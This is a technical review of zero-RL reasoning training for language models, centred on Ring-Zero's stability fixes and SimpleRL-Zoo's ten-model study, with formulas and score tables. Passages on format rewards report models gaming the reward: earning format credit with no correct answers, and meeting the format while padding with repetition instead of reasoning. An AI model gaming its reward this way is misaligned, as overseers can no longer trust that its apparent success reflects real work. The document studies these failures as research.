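$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement in log-odds. Suppose $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$. For a token with $p = 0.99$, the ratio is $0.99 + 0.01\times 3 = 1.02$, which is harmless. For a token with $p = 0.01$, it is 2.98. Disagreements of the same size therefore barely affect confident tokens but badly distort the ratios of rare ones, which are the tokens that CISPO is meant to preserve.

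The team found only small disagreements in a dense model, consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large. The router either selects an expert or doesn't, so a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert and change everything computed afterwards.

The mismatch also biases the update. In the derivation behind Dr. GRPO, the baseline $B$ drops out because the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's own probabilities is zero. If the samples come from a slightly different distribution $q$, the average is

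$$B\sum_v q(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v) \neq 0$$

and the model gets a push that has nothing to do with the reward. One such push is small, but a run makes thousands of updates, and the new weights may be ones on which the engines disagree more.

Weighting each token by $p/q$ corrects the probabilities of the next token, but rare large ratios then dominate the gradient. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues' upper bound on the gradient's error was more than 20 times as large with the exact correction as with no correction. Practical methods therefore cap the weight or drop the token.

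### Correcting the ratio and raising the precision

Ring-Zero takes the numerator of the importance ratio from the training engine and the denominator from the sampling engine:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}} = \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}} \times \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}$$

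The first factor on the right measures how far the model has changed since it sampled the batch, and the second measures how much the engines disagree. The cap of 5 applies to their product.

On the 104B model, the team compared this ratio with two alternatives. A baseline that took both probabilities from the sampling engine collapsed within about 800 steps, as the gap between the engines grew, entropy fell to zero and the reward crashed. The second alternative added IcePop, which drops any token whose ratio between the engines lies outside a fixed interval. That run lasted until about step 2,700. The run with the corrected ratio stayed stable throughout.

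The baseline is unusual. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, say the usual practice is to recompute the old probabilities with the training engine, which keeps the engine difference out of the ratio but doesn't correct for it. Tang and colleagues report no run with that method, so the 800-step collapse doesn't show how soon an ordinary GRPO set-up would fail.

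IcePop's failure is surprising because it had worked for Ant Group before. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on an earlier trillion-parameter model, Ring-1T, shows that GRPO became unstable as the gap between the engines grew, and that IcePop stopped this. In a preliminary test on a model with 16.8 billion parameters, IcePop also outperformed a simple cap on the ratio. But that model scored 63% on AIME 2025 before the test began, so it could already reason. Although neither paper tests this, IcePop may do more harm in a run from a base model, because the tokens with the most distorted ratios are the rare ones that the model still has to learn to use.

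The other numerical fix is to use 32-bit precision where rounding errors matter most. Ring-Zero uses it for the output layer, which produces the logits (the scores that a model gives tokens before the scores become probabilities), and for the softmax inside the attention layers. Elsewhere it uses the 16-bit format BF16, which takes less memory and compute. Both of the 32-bit parts involve exponentials, which magnify rounding errors. Between 16 and 32, for example, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a logit by 0.06 and its exponential by about 6%.

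MiniMax had already made the change to the output layer. Before the change, the reward in its run did not grow, and the correlation between the two engines' probabilities was a little over 0.9. The correlation then rose to about 0.99. The problem had not appeared in MiniMax's smaller dense models. Tang and colleagues say that higher precision removed sudden spikes in the loss, but they show no run without it.

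### GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO on one base model

The team also compared four algorithms on the 104B model with the same data and learning rate. CISPO raised the reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. CISPO was also the most prone to entropy collapse, followed by DAPO, and GRPO was the least prone.

The fourth, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), came from Alibaba's Qwen team. It replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

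$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 3 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then $s_i = 3^{1/1000} \approx 1.0011$. The clipping limits are narrow to match. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004, so this response would contribute no gradient if its advantage were positive. If a response stays within the limits, all its tokens get the same weight.

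The Qwen team developed GSPO for mixture-of-experts models. In a 30-billion-parameter model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts that the router chose for the same response, which made the token ratios fluctuate. Training with GRPO worked normally only if the team recorded the router's earlier choices and reused them, which GSPO didn't require.

In Ring-Zero's comparison, GSPO kept entropy high but responses hardly got longer, and Tang and colleagues consider it unsuited to starting from a base model. The Qwen team's result is consistent with this, because they had started from a model with a cold start, which could already write long reasoning. It is also unclear whether the sequence-level ratio kept responses from getting longer, because GSPO also gives each response the same weight whatever its length, and Tang and colleagues found in a separate test that this kind of averaging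 was enough to keep length flat.

### Longer answers to easy questions

In that test, the token-level loss made responses longer, while the sample-level loss did not. DAPO and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* had instead linked the sample-level loss to unhealthy growth in length. These findings can be reconciled because the sample-level loss divides by response length, which weakens both the reinforcement of long correct answers and the penalty on long wrong ones. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether a model's long responses are more often right or wrong. In a base model that is just starting to reason, the longer attempts may well be better.

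Answers kept getting longer even on questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, which Tang and colleagues call "length inertia". Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but hardly raised the reward. The model could solve about two-thirds of the problems within 4,000 tokens.

The Ring-Zero paper explains the drift toward longer answers on easy questions as a shortcut: the model learns that using more tokens is a safer way to collect reward. That is doubtful, because the reward applies to the whole response, and training pushes the model away from a long wrong response more strongly in total than from a short one. A question also contributes nothing to the policy gradient when all 16 responses to it are correct and properly formatted. The longer answers to easy questions are more likely a side effect of training on harder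 ones, where extra reasoning does help.

Ring-Zero deals with the problem by shortening the examples in stage 2 and switching to the sample-level loss in stage 3.

### Scores by stage and model size

The scores are averages over 64 responses per question. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers.

| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
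|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104B, first RL | 71.2 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 50.3 | |
| 1T, first RL | 89.1 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 66.2 | 59.3 |
| 1T, self-distillation | 92.3 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| 1T, second RL | 93.5 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| 1T, second RL, context window doubled at test time | 94.1 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| 1T, tiered RL, high | 93.2 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 72.7 |
| 1T, tiered RL, medium | 90.9 | 88.1 | 90.8 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
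| 1T, tiered RL, low | 82.3 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

Each stage up to the second round of reinforcement learning improved every score, with larger gains on the harder tests. Tiered training lowered peak performance slightly, which the team attributes partly to interference between the three response lengths, but it allows much shorter responses. Responses in the medium mode average about 8,100 tokens, compared with 20,800 in the high mode, and the AIME 2026 score is only 0.6 points lower.

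The trillion-parameter model reached its first-stage scores in 3,600 steps, while the 104B model was 18 points behind on AIME 2024 after 5,200. Tang and colleagues say the gap widens on harder benchmarks, but their figures don't show this clearly. The gap ranges from 16 to 22 points across six contests and is smallest on HMMT February 2026, where both models score lowest. The comparison may also be flawed. The team says the 104B model needed a hand-designed reward to encourage structure and self-checking, but describes the two configurations as identical and doesn't say whether this run used the reward.

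### Why did removing the KL penalty crash the run?

Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Magistral all dropped the KL penalty, and the two teams that reported testing it found that it hindered training. But when the 104B Ling model was trained without the penalty, the gap between the engines grew without limit, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. The run with the penalty stayed stable.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. DAPO argued that a model learning to reason must move far from its starting point. Since Ring-Zero replaces its reference model every 400 steps, its penalty limits how fast the model moves more than how far. Open-Reasoner-Zero's comparison was also too short to rule out a later crash. But neither point explains why the other projects' full runs, which had no penalty, did not crash.

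All the runs in this table omitted the penalty:

| Run | Starting point | Architecture | Updates per batch | Limit on upward moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base model | Dense | 1 | None in effect | Stable |
| DAPO | Base model | Dense | 16 | Gradient stops at a ratio of 1.28 | Stable |
| *MiniMax-M1* | After supervised fine-tuning | Mixture of experts | 16 | Weight capped | Stable |
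| Ring-Zero 104B, first RL | Base model | Mixture of experts | 8 or 16 | Weight capped at 5 | Crashed |
| Ring-Zero 1T, second RL | Self-distilled model | Mixture of experts | 8 or 16 | Weight capped at 5 | Stable |

Off-policy updates can't be the whole explanation, since DAPO and MiniMax made just as many. A single update per batch doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Countdown puzzle with GRPO. With one update per batch, and therefore no effective clipping, the run improved and then collapsed. A small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. With two updates per batch, training was stable. Open-Reasoner-Zero also made one update per batch but used far larger batches, which may be why it did not collapse.

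The mixture-of-experts design doesn't by itself make the penalty necessary either. MiniMax and Z.ai both trained such models without it. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai combined IcePop with on-policy training and removed the KL term to speed up learning. Ring-Zero's own second round of reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, because it kept the architecture, the two engines and the capped weights, and was stable without the penalty. That round started from a self-distilled model, on which the engines disagreed much less, and used the sample-level loss. The team changed both at once, and it observed the crash on the smaller model and the stable run on the larger one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either change.

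The evidence better fits an explanation based on how strongly the objective amplifies rare tokens. CISPO lacks the clip that stops a token's probability from rising, and a KL penalty can partly replace that clip. Zhang and colleagues found that training with neither an importance ratio nor clipping collapsed unless they added a sufficiently strong KL penalty. In Ring-Zero's comparison of algorithms, those with stronger amplification were less stable. Once a model has learned to reason, words like "wait" are no longer rare, which would explain why the later stage didn't need the penalty.

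MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because MiniMax used CISPO on a base model with no KL term and reported no collapse. But that model was dense, so its two engines probably agreed closely. The most plausible explanation is therefore that CISPO amplifies rare tokens when training starts from a base model, and that a mixture-of-experts model distorts the ratios of those same tokens most. The KL penalty may have little to fix on a small dense model, and *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing it barely changed results on Qwen3-1.7B.

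Removing the penalty from GRPO or DAPO on the 104B model would test this account, but Tang and colleagues report no such run. They also don't say whether the run that crashed used the corrected ratio. If it didn't, the correction alone might have prevented the crash.

### Whether the full pipeline is still zero RL

The first stage is zero RL by any ordinary definition, but the second round of reinforcement learning isn't, because it starts from a model fine-tuned on worked reasoning examples. Tang and colleagues still list every stage under "Zero RL" in their results, along with DeepSeek-R1, which had a cold start.

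The later stages show that the examples needn't come from people or from a stronger model. DeepSeek also took much of R1's cold-start data from R1-Zero, but people and another model rewrote it. In Ring-Zero, the same model wrote, selected and shortened the examples, and outside tools were used only to check answers. The full pipeline is better described as self-training that begins with zero RL. The scores to compare with R1-Zero's are those from the first stage, before self-distillation and the second round of reinforcement learning added 4.4 points on AIME 2024 and 11.9 on HMMT February 2026.

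### Outside evidence

Ring-Zero ran on 320 Nvidia H200 processors. No independent group appears to have repeated it, and no other zero-RL run of similar size seems to have appeared in 2026. Other work supports individual parts of the method. MiniMax still uses CISPO in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), with an upper cap on the weights and a lower limit of zero. In tests on mixture-of-experts models, Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that their own capped correction beat uncorrected training at every positive threshold they tried, and that raising very small weights to a minimum reduced accuracy. The second finding supports Ring-Zero's decision to cap the weights only from above.

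## SimpleRL-Zoo: one recipe on ten base models

Most open reproductions started from Qwen2.5, so their success could be partly due to something specific to Qwen. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tests this by applying nearly the same procedure to ten base models from four families. Some of these models could barely do mathematics before training, which makes the project useful for learning where zero RL struggles.

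SimpleRL-Zoo grew out of a smaller experiment. Days after DeepSeek released R1, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that they had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining, using PPO and 8,000 MATH problems. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 30.2 to 48.8. Its responses got shorter at first, because training discouraged the base model's tendency to write code alongside its explanations, and later got longer. The team also reported an "aha moment" after a few training steps. In later slides, *SimpleRL*, the team called Qwen models "kinda special" and asked whether the reproductions' conclusions are specific to Qwen.

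### The recipe and its exceptions

The team used GRPO with a token-level loss, a small KL penalty and the usual clipping range of 0.2. At each step, the model answered 1,024 questions 8 times each, with at most 8,192 tokens per answer. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format.

The problems came from MATH and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The team made three sets of about 8,000 problems each: easy (GSM8K and MATH level 1), medium (MATH levels 1 to 4) and hard (MATH levels 3 to 5). A hundred training steps go through one set about 13 times. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero used larger sets.

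The difficulty of the problems, the prompt, and the KL coefficient differed between models. The simple version of the prompt only asks for step-by-step reasoning, while the full version uses Qwen's chat format and asks for the final answer in a box. Models that were poor at following instructions produced a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training when given the full prompt. The KL coefficient was 0.0001 for models up to 14B and 0.001 for the two larger ones.

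| Base model | Problems | Prompt | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Easy | Simple | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Simple | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | Full | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | Full | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | Simple | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | Simple | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
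| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | Full | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | Full | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | Full | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | Full | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |

The averages cover GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, the AMC 2023 contest, OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and Minerva Math (university-level science and mathematics questions).

### What the gains consist of

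Every model's average score rose, but the models improved at different things. Llama-3.1-8B went from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K, which accounts for 6.6 points of its 11.4-point average gain. Its AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 samples, stayed at 0.2%. GSM8K accounts for an even larger share of Mistral-7B's gain. Training mostly made these two models more reliable at grade-school arithmetic. Mistral-Small-24B, by contrast, gained at least 25 points each on MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AMC, and rose from 0.5% to 13.1% on AIME.

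Qwen2.5-32B rose from 4.5% to 27.2% on AIME. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero trained the same base model to about 50%, using more training problems and, in DAPO's case, a higher limit on response length. The small recipe therefore shows that a model improves with zero RL, but not how much it could improve.

Except for the avg@32 figures, the team also evaluated the base models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, but the trained models with ordinary random sampling. Greedy decoding probably helped the stronger base models, so this mismatch is more likely to understate the gains than to exaggerate them. On AIME, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.0% with greedy decoding and averaged 4.5% with sampling. However, the team may have chosen checkpoints by their benchmark scores, which would exaggerate the gains. For all six trained models that averaged above 1% on AIME over 32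 runs, the reported single-run score was higher than that average. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 40.0% against 24.0%. Chance should have put some of the single-run scores below the average. Since AIME is only one of six benchmarks, this difference adds at most 2.7 points to any model's overall average.

It is even less clear what the baselines measure. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.4% on MATH-500 in the January experiment and 63.6% in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The weights were the same, so the 11-point difference must come from the evaluation.

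The clearest sign is that Mistral-Small-24B improved from 31.7% to 78.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, after training on 8,000 mathematics problems. MMLU questions have four options, so 31.7% is close to guessing, and mathematics problems can't have added knowledge of law or history. The model must already have contained most of the answers and failed to give them in a usable form. The team, however, counts the improvement as generalisation. The model's response to one contest problem consisted of the words "Step-by-step solution:" and a fragment of a formatting marker. Some of the gain in mathematics probably also comes from giving answers in a usable form, although better formatting alone is unlikely to explain the gains on AIME. The team cites a rise in pass@k as evidence that training did more than tidy up answers.

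### Looking past response length

Average response length was the usual sign that a model was learning to reason, but a few responses that never finish can distort it. Suppose 100 responses have 600 tokens each. If five of them instead loop until they reach the evaluation limit of about 16,000 tokens, the average rises from 600 to about 1,370, although the other 95 have not changed.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* therefore reports the share of responses that hit the length limit, which it calls the clip ratio (unrelated to clipping in PPO), and the average length of the responses that ended on their own. For most models, the clip ratio stayed below 5% while finished responses got longer, so the growth was not an artifact of truncation. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 in 80 steps. For Mistral-7B, the clip ratio was high and the length of finished responses fluctuated,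 because much of its output was gibberish.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only model whose responses did not get longer. Its finished responses stayed about the same length with both PPO and GRPO, and its overall average length changed mostly because of truncation. The team suggests that the model's context window of about 4,000 tokens left little room for longer responses and that the MATH problems were too easy for it. Some of the growth in response length that the team had reported for this model in January may therefore also have come from truncation.

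Length also doesn't show what the extra text contains. To find out, the team had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, label the trained models' responses to OlympiadBench problems for four behaviours:

- verification, which means checking an intermediate result;
- backtracking, which means noticing an error and changing the approach;
- subgoal setting, which means splitting the problem into smaller steps;
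- enumeration, which means working through the possible cases.

DeepSeek and Open-Reasoner-Zero had instead looked for words such as "wait" and "recheck". The two methods can give very different results. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, seven such words and phrases stayed rare throughout training, while the labelled behaviours increased a good deal. The team read the responses and found models substituting a solution back into an equation or trying a second case without using any of the words.

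### Longer without new behaviour, and new behaviour

In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the four behaviours were common before training and changed little, even though responses got longer and accuracy rose by about 15 points. In the two smallest Qwen models, the main change was in subgoal setting, which became four to five times as common.

The models from other families changed more. Enumeration and verification became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking went from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. Mistral-7B showed no such increase.

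This weakens the evidence for the "aha moments" that early reproductions reported in Qwen2.5 models, since most of those models already checked their work before training. But it supports the original claim about R1-Zero, because self-checking became common in models that had rarely checked their work before.

One example from Mistral-Small-24B shows the kind of behavior the label can cover. The problem asks for numbers $a \neq 0$ and $b$ that make two polynomials equal, which requires $b + 2a = -3$ and $2ab + a^2 = 0$. The trained model tries $b = 0$, gets $a = -\tfrac{3}{2}$, finds that the second expression is then $\tfrac{9}{4}$ instead of 0, and looks for another solution. It ends with the correct answer, $(-2, 1)$, whereas the base model had simply asserted $(-1, -1)$.

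The paper's example of backtracking in DeepSeek-Math-7B is less impressive. The model correctly works out that $a = 27$, then makes a mistake in listing the numbers. When it checks their average, it gets 23 instead of 42. It tries again, gets an average of 27, which is also wrong, and gives 27 as its answer. GPT-4o's label is fair, since the model did check and retry, but the retry fixed nothing. Because the final answer is still right, the response would have earned the full reward in training, which would have reinforced every token in it, including the useless check.

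The labels have other weaknesses. GPT-4o is instructed to look actively for beneficial behaviours, and a longer response has more places to find one. A low starting level can also be misleading, because a base model that breaks off after three words shows no verification, even though it might be able to verify a solution if it reached one. The rise from 0% to 50% in Mistral-Small-24B is too large to dismiss, but it may combine learning to check with learning to answer at all.

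### Problems that are too hard or too easy

The team trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on each of the three sets of problems. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder, whereas Qwen2.5-7B did best on the hard set. On that set, Mistral-7B's responses became much longer, its accuracy did not improve, and training collapsed. Training on easier problems gave Qwen2.5-7B lower accuracy and shorter responses, and on the easy set its responses shrank during training.

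Much of this follows from the fact that GRPO learns only from questions with mixed results. Before training, Mistral-7B solved 21.2% of GSM8K and 4.2% of MATH-500. If every problem in a set were equally hard, a group of 8 responses would contain at least one correct answer

$$1-(1-0.212)^8 \approx 85\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-(1-0.042)^8 \approx 29\%$$

of the time. The hard set leaves out MATH's two easiest levels, so the true figure there is lower still. For Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 88.2% of GSM8K, the waste is at the other end. All 8 responses would be correct in at least 37% of groups. On problems that it solves 65% of the time, as on MATH-500, this would happen in only 3%.

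A lack of usable groups explains slow learning, but not a collapse or shrinking responses. On easy problems, short solutions are usually enough and each further step is another chance to make a mistake, so rewarding correctness may favour shorter responses. The collapse is harder to explain, but perhaps the few correct answers were often lucky guesses after bad reasoning, and training then reinforced that reasoning.

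Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Ring-Zero all moved to harder problems as the model improved, and this experiment supports that practice. However, it covers only two models, and the easy set differs from the others in source as well as difficulty. Its GSM8K problems are word problems about everyday situations that use whole-number arithmetic.

### Format rewards

A program has to find an answer before it can check it, so every project depends on format to some degree. The dispute is about whether to reward format separately. *SimpleRL-Zoo* compared its correctness-only reward with a strict version that gave −1 to any response without a boxed answer. Under the strict version, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly got longer without getting better, and the run collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its chains of thought became much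 shorter.

Tang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion with Ring-Zero's 104B model. They compared two format rules. The loose rule only required the reasoning to be inside a pair of tags. The strict rule required tags around both the reasoning and the answer, followed immediately by the end-of-text token. With the loose rule, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model kept writing garbled text after its answer. The strict rule prevented this, and the team used it in every stage.

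The two experiments don't contradict each other, because *SimpleRL-Zoo* compared a strict format rule with none, while Ring-Zero compared a strict one with a loose one. The strict rules also differed. One was about boxes and the other was about how the response ends, and only the second stops a model from rambling after the box.

The size of the reward matters as well:

| Reward | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format |
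|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimpleRL-Zoo*, default | 1 | 1 if the checker finds the answer | 0 | 0 |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo*, strict test | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Magistral, without bonuses | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ring-Zero | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The last row follows Ring-Zero's formula, which adds the two parts. Tang and colleagues also write that only properly terminated responses get any credit, in which case a right answer in the wrong format would earn 0.)

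The strict test gives a wrong answer in a box a higher reward (0) than a correct answer without one (−1). Suppose that Llama-3.1-8B answers a question 8 times, with one correct response without a box, two wrong responses with a box, and five wrong responses without one. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two boxed wrong answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the only correct answer gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct response less likely. A model that rarely uses boxes and rarely finds the answer would produce many groups like this.

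That can't be what happened to Qwen2.5-7B, which used boxes from the start. When every response has a box, the strict reward is the same as the default one. The exceptions would mostly be responses that hit the length limit before reaching the box, and these got −1 instead of 0. For this model, the format penalty may have acted as a length penalty, which would fit the shorter chains of thought. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

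Ring-Zero's problem arises in models that don't stop on their own. Once a response contains a correct answer that satisfies the loose rule, further text doesn't lower the reward, so training reinforces the garbled ending along with the solution. A base model has no strong tendency to stop, although Qwen2.5 models may be an exception if their pretraining included many questions with complete answers.

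Results from other projects mostly fit this division. Qwen models learn format easily. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* found that a suitable prompt was enough to make most of the base model's responses well-formed, and that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and open to reward hacking. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models from the Qwen and DeepSeek-distilled Qwen lines with several prompt templates at once. A reward that counted the required tags, without checking their order, was enough to teach each format. Without these format rewards, the models ignored the instructions and training collapsed early.

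Llama models have more trouble. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which applied the approach to translation, Llama-3.1 learned the required tags much more slowly than Qwen2.5 and tended to satisfy the format without doing the reasoning. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B typically opened with an empty box and then repeated itself up to the length limit, while Qwen2.5-3B's responses grew steadily longer under the same kind of training. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Llama base models trained on the Countdown puzzle at first learned only to earn the format reward. After getting past that, they still guessed one expression and padded it with repetition or gibberish. A little supervised fine-tuning on the format gave Llama-3.2-3B a normal learning curve, although a run with this warm-up is not strictly zero RL.

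*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the extreme case, in which the format reward is perfect and accuracy is zero. This can happen because a model can earn an added format reward without solving anything. Such rewards have still helped elsewhere. *Logic-RL* lists a stringent format reward among the reasons for the stable training of a 7B model on logic puzzles. In *SSRL* (2025), a model has to reason and act as its own search engine in separate marked sections. A format reward improved both base and instruction-tuned models in this setup, and without it, responses grew drastically longer.

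The evidence therefore supports a rule that makes responses end after the answer, at least for base models that otherwise keep writing. It counts against penalties so large that a wrong answer in the correct format scores higher than a right answer that breaks the format, especially for weak base models. When the model can't follow the format at all, a simpler prompt is an easier fix. No one seems to have run the decisive test of applying Ring-Zero's ending rule to Llama-3.1-8B, with and without a penalty for correct answers that break it.

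### What one set of hyperparameters can show

SimpleRL-Zoo used the same settings for every model, without searching for the best learning rate or batch size for each. Four models from outside the Qwen family still improved by 11 to 22 points, so zero RL is clearly not limited to Qwen. The lack of per-model tuning makes these gains more convincing.

A failure under shared settings is harder to interpret, because the settings may not suit that model. Mistral-7B might have needed more responses per question. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets at least one correct answer in 34% of groups of 8 responses, but in 81% of groups of 32. On Mistral-Small-24B, groups of 32 led to an average score about 6 points higher than groups of 8 after 100 steps, but required four times as many responses. Groups of 1 or 4 made training unstable. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the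 responses are, also mattered. Qwen2.5-0.5B did better when trained at 1.0 or 1.2 than at 0.6 or 0.8.

The gains also can't be used to rank the base models, because the training problems, prompts and KL coefficients varied. Llama-3.1-8B gained less than Qwen2.5-7B, for example, but it trained on easier problems with a different prompt. The team had good reason to vary the setup, because the difficulty experiment suggests that a fully uniform recipe would have failed on some models.

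A few pairs of models do share all three settings. The most informative pair is Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B, which both trained on the hard problems with the full prompt and the larger KL coefficient. Verification and backtracking went from rare to common in the Mistral model but barely changed in the Qwen model, which already had them. The recipe and the modest difference in size are unlikely to explain this, so the difference probably comes from what the models learned in pretraining.

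## What the base models could already do

Several groups have examined whether the Qwen2.5 base models used in most of the reproductions could already do much of what the training appeared to teach. If they could, zero RL adds less than the gains suggest.

### What a prompt template hides

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested six base models on 500 MATH questions without a prompt template, so each model saw only the text of the question. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each response tried to answer the question. The Qwen2.5 models tried every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero, tried least often, and the DeepSeek and Llama models tried more often with a template. With suitable templates, all six models found some correct answers within eight attempts, and the Qwen2.5 models found the most.

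The prompt also had a large effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. The average covers AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four solved examples in the prompt | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's chat template | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| No template | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| After reinforcement learning with Qwen's template | 80.0 | 51.4 |

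Reinforcement learning raised the average by 24.9 points over the untrained model's score with the chat template, which the training run used, and by 13.2 points over the untrained model's best score. If the baseline were the score with R1-Zero's template, the gain would seem to be 51 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt and needs no training. On MATH-500, the untrained model scores 11 points higher with few-shot prompting than with the chat template.

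*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that Alibaba may have pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, an unfamiliar template would only hurt their performance.

A second experiment supports this view. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three prompt formats and four question sets. The formats gave very different starting scores, but with a suitable question set, each reached an average of about 40%. With Qwen's template, the best set was GSM8K. Training on its grade-school problems nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test benchmarks. These problems can't have taught the model competition mathematics, so the training must mostly have made existing ability usable. With R1-Zero's template, which suits the model badly, narrow question sets led to lower final scores.

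### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's word counts for R1-Zero did not show whether the base model already wrote "wait" and re-examined its work. The same team ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 500 MATH questions and found that it sometimes did both. In one response, it stops partway through a calculation about Pascal's triangle, writes that it is overthinking, and tries again. Nearly all the other base models also showed self-reflection.

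To count self-reflection, the team combined GPT-4o-mini's judgement with a short list of phrases such as "double-check" and "think again". They left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. They counted a question if at least one of eight responses showed self-reflection, which makes the behaviour look more common than it is in individual responses. If each response independently had a 10% chance of showing it, about 57% of questions would count.

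R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training seems to have amplified an existing habit. It is less clear that the habit helps. The team sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, then compared those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Checking may still be useful, because a model may be more likely to check its work when a solution is already going wrong.

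### Four habits that Llama lacked

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether such habits affect what reinforcement learning can achieve. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the Countdown number puzzle for 250 steps with the same PPO settings. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

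The team used GPT-4o-mini to look for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the target number). Before training, the Qwen model showed all four more often than the Llama model. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters.

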